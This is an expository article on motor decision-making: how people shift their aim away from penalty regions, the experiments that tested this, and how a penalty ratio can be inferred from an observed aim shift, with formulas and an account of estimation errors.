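# Inferring asymmetric loss functions from how human movements hedge against penalties

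## Why people aim away from a penalty

When a quick movement might miss its target and a miss on one side is worse than a miss on the other, people usually aim a little toward the safer side. How far they shift depends on how variable their movements are and how bad the worse miss would be. An observer who knows someone's shift and variability can therefore, in principle, infer how bad that person considers the worse miss. Experimenters often do the reverse, setting the penalty themselves and checking where people aim. Inferring people's aversion from their aim interests some robotics researchers because a machine might use it to learn how much people fear an accident without the accident happening.

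The usual laboratory task uses a touch screen. A green circle appears with a red circle partly overlapping it, and the person has 700 milliseconds to touch the screen. A touch inside the green circle earns 100 points, and a touch inside the red one loses, say, 500. A touch where the circles overlap brings both the reward and the penalty, and a touch outside both scores nothing. Maloney and Zhang explain in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action* (2010) that people moving this fast choose where to aim but only partly control where the finger lands. Someone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes touch the red one.

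### Endpoints, aim points and motor noise

A movement's endpoint is where it lands, and its aim point is where the person meant it to land. Even when the aim point stays the same, the endpoints scatter around it, and the standard deviation of that scatter is the person's motor noise, σ. The scatter is usually close to a bell curve, so along any one direction about two thirds of endpoints fall within one σ of the aim point and about one in twenty lands more than two σ away. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, consider a hypothetical person with a σ of 4.05 mm who is reaching for circles with a radius of 8.97 mm. This person would miss about one time in twelve when aiming at the exact centre.

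Researchers can't observe where a person is aiming, so they estimate it by averaging many endpoints, assuming that the scatter cancels out. *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (2021), for example, averages endpoints over each block of trials. This works only if the person keeps aiming at the same place. In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) asked 120 people to make quick eye movements to a bar, with a reward on one half and a penalty on the other. One participant spent the first block alternating between the bar's left and right edges. The average of those endpoints would lie between the edges, where the participant was not aiming, and the scatter would be mistaken for very imprecise eye movements.

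### The best place to aim

A loss function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for worse outcomes. A gain function is the same rule with the sign reversed, so the two are mathematically equivalent. On the touch screen, the gain function is 100 for green alone, −500 for red alone, −400 for the overlap, and 0 for anywhere else.

The rule for scoring errors can change which movements count as good. Wolpert and Landy (2012), in *Motor control is decision-making*, compare two pairs of movements. In the first pair, both movements miss the target by 2 cm; in the second, one misses by 1 cm and the other by 3 cm. If the loss is the square of the error, the first pair is better, with a total of 8 against 10. If the loss is the size of the error, the pairs tie at 4. If it is the square root of the error, the second pair is better, with 2.73 against 2.83. All three rules are symmetric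 because they treat a miss to the left the same as an equal miss to the right. The touch-screen rule is asymmetric, meaning that errors in one direction bring a larger loss than equal errors in the other. A finger that strays out of the green circle away from the red one forfeits 100 points, while a finger that strays the same distance toward the red circle forfeits the 100 and may lose another 500.

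Because of motor noise, choosing an aim point does not settle what will happen. It settles only how probable each outcome is. The natural way to compare aim points is therefore by expected gain, the average winnings per movement over a long run of movements at the same aim point. To get it, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

expected gain = Σ (value of outcome × probability of that outcome from this aim point)

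The optimal aim point makes this sum as large as possible. If the payoff changes smoothly with position, the sum becomes an integral.

The arithmetic is easiest in one dimension. Suppose the target is a strip 12 mm wide, everything to the left of it is penalty, and everything to the right is worth nothing. The reward is 100 points, the penalty is 500, and σ is 4 mm. There are then three outcomes:

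expected gain = 100 × P(target) − 500 × P(penalty) + 0 × P(neither)

The table gives the result for three values of the aim shift δ, which is the distance from the target's centre to the aim point, measured away from the penalty.

| Aim shift δ | P(target) | P(penalty) | P(neither) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm (centre) | 87% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 53 points |
| 2.4 mm | 80% | 1.8% | 18% | 71 points |
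| 6 mm (far edge) | 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 49 points |

Aiming at the centre hits the target most often but earns 18 points less per movement than aiming 2.4 mm to the right. Aiming at the far edge almost eliminates the penalty, but half the movements then earn nothing. The best aim lies between the centre and the far edge, and in this example it is almost exactly 2.4 mm from the centre. The same trade-off applies in two dimensions to Zhang and Maloney's circles, where the best aim is off-centre, on the side away from the red circle. Its position depends on the scatter of the person's endpoints, where the regions lie and how much each is worth.

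Each small step away from the penalty keeps some movements out of the penalty region but pushes others off the far side of the target. At the centre of the strip, the step is well worth taking, because each movement saved is worth 600 points (the 500 not lost plus the 100 won) and each movement pushed off loses only 100. As the aim point moves further away, the penalty edge falls in the thin tail of the bell curve, so each step quickly saves fewer movements, while it pushes more of them over the far edge. The optimal aim point is where the next step would lose as many points as it gains.

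A larger penalty makes it more valuable to keep each movement out of the penalty region, so the best aim is farther away from it. In the strip example, with σ still at 4 mm, the best aim is 0.9 mm from the centre for a penalty of 100 points and 2.4 mm for a penalty of 500. Making the penalty five times larger therefore less than triples the shift.

More noise also moves the best aim farther from the penalty. It sends more movements over both edges of the target, but someone who has already shifted their aim is closer to the far edge than to the penalty edge, so the chance of crossing the penalty edge rises proportionally more. With the penalty at 500 points, raising σ from 4 mm to 6 mm increases the best shift from 2.4 mm to 5.4 mm, almost to the edge of the target. The best average winnings fall to about 37 points a movement. Someone with that much noise who kept aiming at the centre would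 lose an average of 11 points a movement.

In soccer, for example, a penalty kick is harder to save when the ball goes in close to the post, so a consistent player benefits from aiming there. Wolf and colleagues point out that a less consistent player who aimed there would often hit the post or miss the goal, and would do better aiming nearer the middle.

People respond to both the size of a penalty and the scatter of their shots, at least in the right direction. Määttänen, Palomäki and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a New Risk-Taking Game*, built a computer shooting game in which points rise from 1 to 10 toward the right of a board, and a line at the right-hand end marks the start of a penalty area. Typical penalties are 50 or 100 points, while a single shot can win at most 10. The player picks where to aim, and the program adds a random deviation drawn from a bell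 curve. In the first study, with 51 participants, players aimed further from the line when the penalty was larger and when the "gun" was less accurate. Because the program supplies all the scatter, motor skill doesn't affect the result, which makes it fairly clean evidence that people hedge. Whether they hedge by the right amount is a harder question. People also behave similarly when nobody has announced a penalty. In work that Wolpert and Landy review, people reaching around an obstacle kept further from it when their movements were less certain or their view of it was poor.

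### From the penalty to the aim, and from the aim to the penalty

The calculations above solve the forward problem, which is to find the best aim point from a known penalty, σ and layout. The inverse problem is to infer the penalty that would have made someone's actual aim point the best choice.

In the strip example, suppose the observer knows that σ is 4 mm and the reward is 100 points, but not how large a penalty the person expects for hitting the left side. If the person's endpoints average 0.9 mm to the right of centre, they are acting as if the penalty were about 100 points. If the average is 2.4 mm, they are acting as if it were about 500. Doubling both the reward and the penalty would not change the best aim point, so the observer can infer only the penalty ratio L, which is the penalty for hitting the penalty region divided by the reward for hitting the target. An L of 5 means that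 hitting the penalty region once cancels the reward from hitting the target five times.

Inferring a penalty from a person's aim is more error-prone than calculating the best aim for a known penalty. Expected gain is nearly flat around its peak, so with a true penalty of 500 points, a person who shifts by 2 mm and a person who shifts by 3 mm both earn within a point of the maximum. Neither has much reason to adjust their aim. But an observer who assumed each shift was optimal would infer a penalty of about 350 points from the first and about 850 from the second.

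*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the participant's problem from the researcher's. The participant has to find the action with the lowest expected cost, given uncertain perception and imprecise movements. The researcher has to infer the participant's costs, beliefs and noise from a record of what the participant saw and did. Names for the researcher's task in different fields include cognitive tomography, inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the rewards and costs that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. The researcher still has to infer costs when the experiment displays the payoffs, because participants may have costs of their own, most obviously effort. A person who finds it tiring to reach to the right will aim a little less far to the right, whatever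 the payoffs are.

Outside the laboratory, payoffs are usually not stated. Wolpert and Landy give the example of a wine glass tipping over at dinner. A fast grab might save the wine or splash it over a neighbour's clothes. The person reaching for the glass somehow weighs these outcomes, and their movement is the only evidence of the weights they use.

Inferring a loss function from where people aim also assumes that they aim near the optimal point, an assumption that calculating the optimal point from a known loss function does not need. In 2026, Wolf and colleagues still saw no consensus on whether people can use information about their own variability to optimise their movements. If people regularly shift their aim less than they should, an observer who treats that aim as optimal will regularly underestimate how much they fear the penalty.

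A robot learner would want to infer costs from movements because nobody has written down some of the costs that matter most. Walkers on rough ground are given no figure for the cost of tripping, but, as *Computational elements of natural vision* (2025) notes, they have to allow for it when they decide where to put their feet. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, argue that in realistic settings programmers cannot write a reward function that covers every way a robot might injure someone. But people become more careful when a catastrophe is possible. An operator might slow a robot down when someone is standing close to it, and an observer can learn from the slowing without seeing an injury, much as a young animal learns to fear a predator from its parent's reaction. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian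 Risk Fields*, estimated risk from seven short videos of a person moving objects safely around a tabletop, combined with a language model's ratings of which pairs of objects are dangerous together. Their method needs no footage of a knife near a person or of water spilling on electronics. It ranks risks, but its absolute numbers have no physical meaning. In theory, an aim shift could also give the cost of the accident in units of the reward the person was working for.

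Four things can distort that figure. The observer may measure the person's motor noise wrongly. The person's believed noise, meaning the σ their choices imply they think they have, may differ from their real σ. Their choices may also reflect risk attitude, a liking or dislike for variable outcomes beyond what the average value of those outcomes explains. Finally, people who are still learning a task may not yet have settled on an aim.

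## Experiments in which the penalty is known

Inferring an unknown penalty from someone's aim requires good evidence that people adjust their aim to penalties. Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy looked for that evidence in *Statistical decision theory and the selection of rapid, goal-directed movements* (2003), one of the first studies to use the green and red circles.

### Changing the penalty

In the first of two experiments, five people had 700 milliseconds to earn 100 points by touching a green circle with a radius of 9 mm. Touching the red circle beside it lost them 0, 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition. People might edge away from a red circle simply because it is red, or because their hand tends to drift that way, but these habits would also show up when the penalty was 0. Only the extra shift when the penalty was 100 or 500 points can therefore be a response to the penalty.

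The experimenters chose the layout and the points and measured each person's σ, so they had nothing left to adjust to make the theory fit.

To measure σ, the experimenters pooled each person's movements across conditions. People aim in different places for different penalties, so the standard deviation of all the raw endpoints together would overstate their noise. Subtracting each condition's average endpoint from the endpoints in that condition before pooling corrects for this. The method assumes that the scatter is the same size whatever the penalty, which could be false if, say, people tensed up when 500 points were at stake. Pooling makes the estimate much more precise. A σ estimated from 30 deviations is typically off by about 13%, and one estimated from 300 by about 4%.

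With σ in hand, the expected gain of any aim point is:

expected gain = 100 × P(inside green) − penalty × P(inside red)

A touch in the overlap counts in both terms. Each probability is the share of a two-dimensional bell curve, centred on the aim point, that lies over the circle in question:

P(inside circle) = ∫∫ (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−r² / 2σ²), taken over the circle's area

Here r is the distance from the aim point. The integral has no simple solution unless the person aims at the circle's centre, so a computer evaluates it for many aim points and picks the one with the highest expected gain. The table shows the results for a person with a σ of 4 mm when the red and green circles are the same size.

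| Distance between the circles' centres | Penalty | Expected gain aiming at the green centre | Optimal shift | Expected gain at the optimal aim point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mm | 100 | 51 points | 3.8 mm | 70 points |
| 9 mm | 500 | −112 points | 6.7 mm | 46 points |
| 13.5 mm | 100 | 83 points | 1.7 mm | 86 points |
| 13.5 mm | 500 | 44 points | 3.5 mm | 76 points |

The distance between the circles affects the optimal shift about as much as the size of the penalty does. A 500-point penalty at 13.5 mm calls for nearly the same shift as a 100-point penalty at 9 mm, so an observer who sees a shift of about 3.6 mm can infer very little about the penalty without knowing the layout. When the red circle is close and its penalty is large, even the optimal aim hits the green circle only about 62% of the time.

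The five people shifted further from the red circle when the penalty for hitting it was larger. The experimenters then compared each person's actual shifts with the optimal ones. On a plot of actual against optimal shift, someone who always aims optimally produces points along a line with a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the person shifts too little, and a slope above 1 means they shift too much. The five slopes ranged from 0.68 to 1.38, so where the optimal shift was 5 mm, the person with the lowest slope would typically shift by 3.4 mm and the person with the highest by 6.9 mm.

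Sampling error probably explains only a little of that spread. If a person made 30 movements in each of the four conditions in the table, chance would typically change their slope by about 0.08. An error in σ could change it more. For the one-dimensional strip, the optimal shift grows with the square of σ, so an experimenter who overestimated σ by 10% would overestimate the optimal shift by 21%. Someone who aimed optimally would then appear to have a slope of 0.83.

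The efficiencies were much more alike, from about 98% to about 108%. Efficiency can exceed 100% because the optimal aim point is best only on average, and actual winnings over a limited number of movements also depend on luck. For the strip with a 500-point penalty and a σ of 4 mm, the optimal aim point earns an average of 71 points a movement, but each movement earns 100, 0 or −500, with a standard deviation of 86 points. Over 500 movements, the average for a person aiming there would typically land about 4 points above or below 71, a difference of roughly 5%. Most of that difference comes from how many times they happen to hit the penalty.

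Overestimating σ can also raise efficiency above 100%. If the real σ is 4 mm and the experimenter measures 4.4 mm, they will calculate a maximum of 63 points instead of 71, and someone who aims perfectly will have an efficiency of about 112%. Even when σ is correct, efficiency is not very sensitive to aiming errors, because expected gain is so flat near its peak. On the strip, people with slopes of 0.68 and 1.38 would each lose less than 3% of the available winnings.

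In their second experiment, Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy used layouts with more than one penalty region. With a single red circle, people might follow a crude rule, such as backing away from the red by an amount that feels safe. Extra regions make such rules harder to apply. If two red circles flank the green one, left and right, each centred 13.5 mm from its centre and each carrying a 500-point penalty, backing away from one brings the finger closer to the other. A person with a σ of 4 mm who aims at the green centre loses about 3 points a movement. The two optimal aim points are nearly 8 mm above and below the centre, and aiming at either one earns about 17 points a movement.

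The theory handles such cases without new assumptions, by adding a term to the sum for each added region. People's aims in the second experiment again agreed well with the theory's predictions. A related study by Wu, Trommershäuser and colleagues, *Planning Rapid Movements to Maximize Gain in Scenes With Multiple Regions* (2004), found that people aimed slightly away from the predicted points, though five of its six participants earned as much as the theory predicted, within the margin of error.

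### Changing the noise

These results leave half of the theory untested. People might learn how far to shift for a 500-point penalty without taking into account how much their own endpoints scatter. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the scatter while keeping the payoffs the same.

In *Optimal compensation for changes in task-relevant movement variability* (2005), Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues showed people an altered view of their own fingertip while they reached. On each trial, the researchers shifted the displayed position in a random direction by a random amount, so people could not learn to correct for the shift in advance. People steered by what they saw, and the shifts made their scores less predictable.

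When the added noise is independent of the person's own, the variances add:

total σ = √(own σ² + added σ²)

For someone with a σ of 4 mm, added noise of 4.5 mm brings the total to 6 mm. On the strip, this more than doubles the optimal shift for a 500-point penalty. Someone who kept to the old shift would earn an average of 24 points per movement when they could earn 37.

The participants adjusted their aim quickly, in fewer than 120 trials, even though they would have had little direct evidence about the penalty. On the strip, a person who kept the old aim under the new noise would hit the penalty only about ten times in 120 movements. But they would see on every movement how far the finger landed from where they aimed, and by keeping track of that scatter they could work out a better aim without waiting for penalties to accumulate.

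But over 120 trials, a person could also use a simpler strategy, moving their aim away from the penalty after each penalized touch and back toward it after a run of safe ones, without ever estimating σ. *Optimal compensation* shows that aims come to reflect the noise, which must be true for an observer to use the theory. It does not by itself show how people arrive at those aims. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* (2010) addressed that question by changing the noise during a session.

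### Choosing between two targets

People can find a good aim by trial and error without knowing what it is worth, but to choose well between two layouts they need to know what each is worth, or at least sense which is better. Trommershäuser, Landy and Maloney (2006), in *Sensori-motor choices based on a rapid judgment of expected gain*, had six people make this choice. Each layout had a target circle and an overlapping penalty circle, with its own points and spacing, and the person had to pick one and touch it within the usual 700 milliseconds.

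Each layout amounts to a lottery, but nobody states the probabilities, and they differ from person to person. For one participant, with a σ of 3.81 mm, one layout was worth 69 points at its optimal aim point and the other was worth 77. Both values would be different for a participant with more scatter, and for some pairs of layouts the better choice might also change.

The participants first completed a practice session, in which the time limit gradually tightened until their speed and scatter settled. They then pointed at single layouts for a session, and shifted further for larger penalties and for closer penalty circles, as the five people in 2003 had. In the next two sessions, they chose by pointing, using layouts they had not seen before. In the last two sessions, they chose by pressing a key, and the computer simulated the payoff from the movements they had made earlier.

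People preferred the layout with the higher expected gain whether they pointed or pressed a key. Because the layouts were new, they couldn't have relied on remembering how much they usually won on each one. *Humans Rapidly Estimate Expected Gain in Movement Planning* (2006), the journal article on the same experiment, adds that movements made while choosing were as efficient as movements toward a single layout.

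The preference was far from perfect, though. Trommershäuser and colleagues modelled each choice as a comparison with some random error in it, so that a person picks layout 2 when:

(expected gain of layout 2 − expected gain of layout 1) + ε > 0

The error ε follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation estimated at between 13 and 28 points. Someone choosing between layouts worth 69 and 77 points would pick the better one 73% of the time if the standard deviation were 13 points, and 61% of the time if it were 28. If the layouts differed by 30 points, those figures would rise to 99% and 86%. People could therefore tell a good layout from a bad one, but did not do much better than chance when the two were close in value.

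Perhaps the participants had little reason to try harder. A thousand points were worth 10 cents, so the difference between 69 and 77 points was less than a tenth of a cent. A 500-point penalty, the largest in the pointing session, cost 5 cents. That is much less serious than an accident a person dreads, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same relation between penalty and aim holds as penalties become that severe.

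### Hedging during the movement

Touching a screen is a short and rather artificial movement, and people may not hedge as well when they have more to coordinate. *Risk Optimisation in Action* (2024), by Zahno, Beck and colleagues, moved the task into virtual reality, where people threw balls at a target circle partly overlapped by a penalty circle. Each of its three experiments had 20 participants. A hit on the target earned 100 points. In the first experiment, the penalty was either 0 or 500 points, and the distance between the circles was 30, 45 or 60 cm (1, 1.5 or 2 times the target's radius). The third experiment added a penalty of 2,000 points.

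The researchers recorded where each ball landed and where the person last looked before starting to throw. They took this final fixation as a sign of where the person planned to aim. Earlier studies had recorded only endpoints.

With no penalty, both the final fixations and the landing points centred on the target. With a penalty, both shifted away from the penalty circle, and further when the circles were closer together. The 2,000-point penalty produced even larger shifts. These results match the touch-screen result, in a harder task and with more people. However, the balls landed further from the penalty circle and closer to the optimal aim point than the participants' final fixations.

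The evidence for this gap between fixations and landing points is weaker than the evidence for the shifts themselves. In *Risk Optimisation During Ongoing Movements* (2023), Zahno, Beck and colleagues reported that the combination of penalty and distance had very large effects on both fixations and landing points in the first experiment, with partial eta squared values of 0.81 and 0.84. (Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for, once other effects are set aside.) The value for the difference between fixations and landing points was 0.16 (p = 0.030). That result alone would be weak evidence, but the gap appeared again in the second and third experiments. The second also ruled out the possibility that the most eye-catching part of the scene caused the gap.

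Zahno and colleagues suggest that people keep weighing the risk after they start to move. They propose that the initial plan hedges too little and that the motor system continues to shift the throw away from the penalty while the arm is moving. *Risk optimization during ongoing movement* (2025), the full paper on the three experiments, supports this with an analysis showing that the shift kept growing until the last phases of the movement.

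These results have other possible explanations. A throw planned from the start to go to the right of the target will usually move further from the path of a central throw as it proceeds, so a finished plan could account for part of the growing shift. People may also not look exactly where they mean to hit. They might fixate a spot just inside the target because it is a handy landmark, while intending to throw a little wide of it. A constant habit of throwing to one side is easier to rule out, because it would have produced the gap even without a penalty. The paper presents continued hedging as a hypothesis, which seems right.

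Whichever explanation is correct, an observer who wants to infer a penalty should use the landing points, because an estimate based on gaze would understate how much the person worries about the penalty. Gaze does have the advantage of being available before the throw, which could matter when a machine is monitoring someone near a hazard.

### How far to trust one person's aim

The experiments give an observer good reason to expect aims to shift with both the penalty and the noise. Their results are more consistent than researchers' interpretations of them. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* (2020) treats the near-optimal aims as a sign that people accurately take their own variability into account. Zhang and colleagues do not consider the experiments particularly sensitive tests of what people know about that variability.

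When inferring a penalty from people's movements, it is safer not to assume that they hedge optimally. In the 2003 experiment, the people with slopes of 0.68 and 1.38 lie on either side of the optimum, so the group average looks closer to optimal than most individuals do. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* (2015) found that people in a timing task missed the optimum when the gain function was asymmetric, which is the case of interest here.

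Comparisons within one person are more reliable. If someone's shift grows while their noise and the layout stay the same, they are probably responding to a larger penalty, even if they always shift too little or too much. Estimates of the penalty's size are less reliable. On the 500-point strip, with a σ of 4 mm, an observer who assumed every aim was optimal would infer a penalty of about 240 points from someone with a slope of 0.68 and about 1,100 from someone with a slope of 1.38.

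## Calculating a penalty from an aim point

An observer needs a rule to calculate the penalty from how far someone aims from a target's centre. Finding that rule takes a few lines of algebra for a strip with a penalty on one side, but most layouts require a computer.

### The strip formula

Let the strip have width w. Landing on it earns 1 point, landing beyond its left edge loses L points, and landing beyond its right edge carries no penalty. Because the reward is 1, L is also the penalty ratio. As before, δ is the aim shift and σ is the motor noise.

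The penalty edge is then w/2 + δ from the aim point and the far edge is w/2 − δ from it. If Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve lying below the point z standard deviations above its mean, then:

expected gain = Φ((w/2 − δ)/σ) − (1 + L) × Φ(−(w/2 + δ)/σ)

The first term is the probability that a movement lands short of the far edge. Some of these movements land in the penalty region, and the second term corrects for them. It contains 1 + L because each one forfeits the reward of 1 and also incurs the penalty L.

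At the best aim point, the derivative of the expected gain with respect to δ is zero. The derivative of Φ is the height of the bell curve, which is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so the condition becomes:

exp(−(w/2 − δ)² / 2σ²) = (1 + L) × exp(−(w/2 + δ)² / 2σ²)

In other words, the person should aim where the bell curve is 1 + L times as high at the far edge as at the penalty edge. Taking natural logarithms and expanding the squares leaves wδ/σ² = ln(1 + L), which gives both the best shift for a known penalty and the penalty implied by an observed shift:

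δ = σ² × ln(1 + L) / w

L = exp(wδ/σ²) − 1

Suppose the strip is 18 mm wide, the same as the green circle in the 2003 experiment, and σ is 4 mm. The best shift is 1.6 mm when L is 5, 4.1 mm when L is 100, and 8.2 mm when L is 10,000. Making the penalty a hundred times larger, from 100 to 10,000, only doubles the shift. An observer who infers the penalty from the shift therefore doubles the estimate of 1 + L for every extra 0.6 mm.

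The best aim can even lie outside the target. On this strip, that happens only when L reaches about 25,000, but on a narrower target it happens at a much lower L. *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning* (Hudson, Maloney and Landy, 2008) tested a similar arrangement in time instead of space. Five people earned 12 cents for touching a screen within a time window that extended only 0.6σ either side of its centre. In some conditions, they lost 36 cents for arriving just outside the window on one side. With an L of 3 and a w of 1.2σ, the formula puts the best arrival time 1.16σ from the centre, well outside the window. Someone aiming at the centre would lose between 4 and 5 cents per reach on average, while aiming at the best time would gain them about 1.6 cents. These figures are approximate, because people's timing gets less consistent as a movement takes longer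 and the formula assumes a fixed σ.

The same equation appears in signal detection theory, a standard account of how people make decisions from unclear evidence. There, a person has to say which of two stimuli produced the evidence, and sets a criterion c for how much evidence to require before answering "the second". Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the criterion that produces the most correct answers:

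c = ln(probability of first stimulus / probability of second stimulus) / d′

Here d′ measures how easy the stimuli are to tell apart. Replacing d′ with w/σ, c with δ/σ, and the ratio of probabilities with 1 + L gives the strip formula. When the answers also carry different payoffs, the ratio of probabilities is multiplied by the ratio of payoffs, a result that Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) already described as familiar in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*. A person might therefore set a high criterion because a wrong "second" carries a large penalty or because they think the second stimulus is rare, and we can't tell which from the criterion alone.

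### Circles and other layouts

The strip is a simplified layout, and its formula can give very wrong answers for other layouts. With circles 18 mm across whose centres are 13.5 mm apart, a σ of 4 mm and an L of 5, the best shift is about 3.5 mm. Putting that shift into the strip formula gives an L of about 50 instead of 5. With the centres 9 mm apart, the best shift is 6.7 mm and the formula gives nearly 1,900. The formula fails because the red circle overlaps the green one, so a person has to shift their aim much further to avoid it than if the penalty began at the target's edge.

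For circles, the observer has to repeat the numerical search for the best aim point at a range of values of L, then find the value whose best shift matches the observed shift. With one target and one penalty circle, the best shift always increases with L, so only one value matches.

Even a small change to the strip can rule out the simple formula. In two of their four conditions, Hudson and colleagues left a gap between the reward window and the penalty. The penalty began 1.35σ from the window's centre, and movements ending in the gap earned and lost nothing. If σ is constant, the best arrival time, found numerically, is 0.56σ from the centre, about half the shift required without the gap. In *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, the score rose steadily up to a boundary line and fell to zero beyond it. The expected gain still has an exact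 formula there, as it does for any gain function made of straight-line pieces.

Some layouts also make the inference less sensitive to mistakes. On the 18 mm strip with a σ of 4 mm, misjudging the shift by 1 mm changes the inferred 1 + L by a factor of about 3. With the circles 9 mm apart, the best shift grows from 3.8 mm to 6.7 mm as L rises from 1 to 5, so the same mistake in that range changes it by a factor of only about 1.5. Making the regions overlap therefore helps an experimenter who wants to infer penalties.

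### Errors in the aim point

An aim point estimated from n endpoints has a standard error of σ/√n. On the strip, multiplying by w/σ² converts this to an error in the logarithm of 1 + L:

standard error of ln(1 + L) = w / (σ√n)

With 40 movements, a σ of 4 mm and an 18 mm strip, the standard error of the aim point is 0.63 mm. The 95% interval extends 1.2 mm either way, so the inferred 1 + L could be about four times too high or too low. If L is really 100, the observer could infer anything from 24 to about 400. If L is really 5, the inferred value could be anything from 0.5, a penalty smaller than the reward, to 23.

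Researchers often have to use fewer movements, because people may change their aim over a long session. *Competition Rather Than Observation* estimated the aim point from blocks of 10 movements. On the strip, 10 movements would leave 1 + L uncertain by a factor of 16 in each direction. When L is 5, about one block in ten would have an average endpoint on the penalty side of the centre. For those blocks, the formula would give a negative L, which would mean that the person wanted to hit the penalty region.

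Collecting more data improves the estimate slowly. Estimating 1 + L to within a factor of two takes about 160 movements, and estimating it to within 10% takes about 8,600. Narrowing the target is more effective. Hudson and colleagues used windows 1.2σ wide and recorded 64 movements in each condition, which under the strip formula would place an L of 3 between about 2.0 and 4.4. The drawback is that even with the best aim, people would land in that window on only about a quarter of their reaches.

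Neither remedy removes a constant bias. If a person's hand drifts 1 mm to the right on every reach, an observer who mistakes the drift for caution will overestimate 1 + L about threefold on the 18 mm strip, no matter how many movements they record. A zero-penalty condition like the one in the 2003 experiment lets the observer measure the drift and subtract it.

### Errors in the motor noise

The strip formula contains σ twice over, once when the person chooses an aim and again when the observer interprets it, and the two values may differ. Call the person's believed noise σb and the observer's figure σo. The person shifts by σb² × ln(1 + L) / w. Putting that shift into the observer's formula gives:

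inferred (1 + L) = (true (1 + L))^((σb/σo)²)

The person's actual motor noise does not appear in this equation. An observer who measures that noise perfectly will still infer the wrong penalty if the person misjudges it. The target's width does not appear either, so narrowing the target does not reduce this kind of error.

The table shows what happens on the 18 mm strip when the believed noise is 4 mm and the observer's estimate of it is 10% too low or too high.

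| True L | Best shift | Inferred L, σo 10% too low | Inferred L, σo 10% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 mm | 8 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 4.1 mm | about 300 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 mm | about 87,000 | about 2,000 |

An error in the aim point multiplies 1 + L by the same factor whether the penalty is small or large. An error in σ raises 1 + L to a power, so its effect grows with the penalty. Underestimating σ by 10% inflates an L of 5 by about 60%, an L of 100 threefold, and an L of 10,000 almost ninefold.

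Errors of 10% in σ are easy to make, because an estimate from 10 endpoints is typically off by about 24% and one from 40 endpoints by about 11%. For this reason, *Competition Rather Than Observation* estimated σ from the previous 40 trials, whereas the same group's earlier work had used each block of 10. The fourfold interval for 40 movements assumed that the observer knew σ exactly. If the observer has to estimate σ from the same 40 endpoints, an L of 100 becomes uncertain by more than a factor of ten in each direction.

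Measuring σ in a separate session, with many movements, creates a different problem, because a σ measured on one target may be wrong for another. Jarvstad, Hahn and colleagues (2014), in *Are perceptuo-motor decisions really more optimal than cognitive decisions?*, found that people reached more precisely for small targets than for large ones, although they could reach equally precisely for both when asked to. It is safest to measure σ with the same target, time limit and payoffs as the movements the observer wants to interpret.

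### The flat peak of expected gain

So far the person has aimed at exactly the best point for their beliefs, but people gain little from aiming so precisely. On the 18 mm strip with a σ of 4 mm and an L of 5, a person earns an average of 0.94 points per movement by aiming at the best point and 0.91, about 97% as much, by aiming at the centre. An observer who treated the central aim as optimal would conclude that the person saw no penalty.

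Any shift from 0.7 to 2.5 mm earns at least 99% of the maximum, but the observer would infer an L of 1.2 from a shift of 0.7 mm and 16 from a shift of 2.5 mm. The peak is sharper for larger penalties. When L is 100, aiming at the centre loses points on average, and only shifts from 3.6 to 4.6 mm earn at least 99% of the maximum. Even from shifts in this narrower range, the observer would infer values of L from 56 to about 180.

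With circular targets, too, expected winnings change little near the best aim point. Jarvstad and colleagues worked through a layout from the 2003 study with a reward and a penalty of 100 points each, using the scatter of one of its participants. Based on their hit probabilities, aiming at the centre of the green circle earns about 95% as much as the best aim point. Aiming somewhat too far from the red circle also earns nearly as much. One such aim point earns about 97%, and a standard test would not distinguish it from optimal performance. Finding that people's winnings are "statistically indistinguishable from optimal" is therefore weak evidence that their aim is optimal, which the inverse calculation requires.

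Hudson and colleagues had the same difficulty working out what people knew about their own timing. They compared an optimal model with five others in which people ignored or misjudged part of their timing noise. The arrival times favoured the optimal model by odds of nearly 15 to 1. But the researchers could not tell the models apart by winnings, because the differences in expected gain were small compared with chance variation.

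Winterfeldt and Edwards argued in 1973 that flat peaks are almost unavoidable when people choose from a continuous range of responses, and remarked that researchers had already rediscovered this "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". In one of their examples, a person judges which of two objects is brighter and earns 1 cent for each correct answer. The best rule is to choose the first object whenever it is more than 50% likely to be the brighter one. If all probabilities are equally common, someone who used a threshold anywhere between 25% and 75% would lose at most about 8% of the available winnings. Yet the payoff ratio that would make the threshold ideal varies ninefold over that range, from a correct "first" paying three times as much as a correct "second" at 25% to a third as much at 75%.

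Paying people more does not necessarily make them more precise. As Winterfeldt and Edwards point out, multiplying every payoff by ten makes each mistake cost ten times as much, but still the same percentage of the winnings. If people care about percentages, they will be no more precise than before.

A flat peak can also lead the observer to underestimate the penalty. *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases* models monkeys as adjusting their behaviour only until the reward is good enough. Someone who chose an aim point this way, starting at the centre of the strip and moving away from the penalty until they earned 99% of the maximum, would stop at about 0.7 mm when L is 5. The observer would infer an L of 1.2. Averaging over many people who choose their aim this way will not correct the underestimate.

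### Reading the 2003 results backwards

The 2003 experiment gives some idea of how large these errors might be in practice, because its participants knew the penalty. The slopes relating their actual shifts to the optimal ones ranged from 0.68 to 1.38. On a strip, someone with a slope of s shifts s times too far, and an observer who assumes the shift is optimal will infer:

inferred (1 + L) = (true (1 + L))^s

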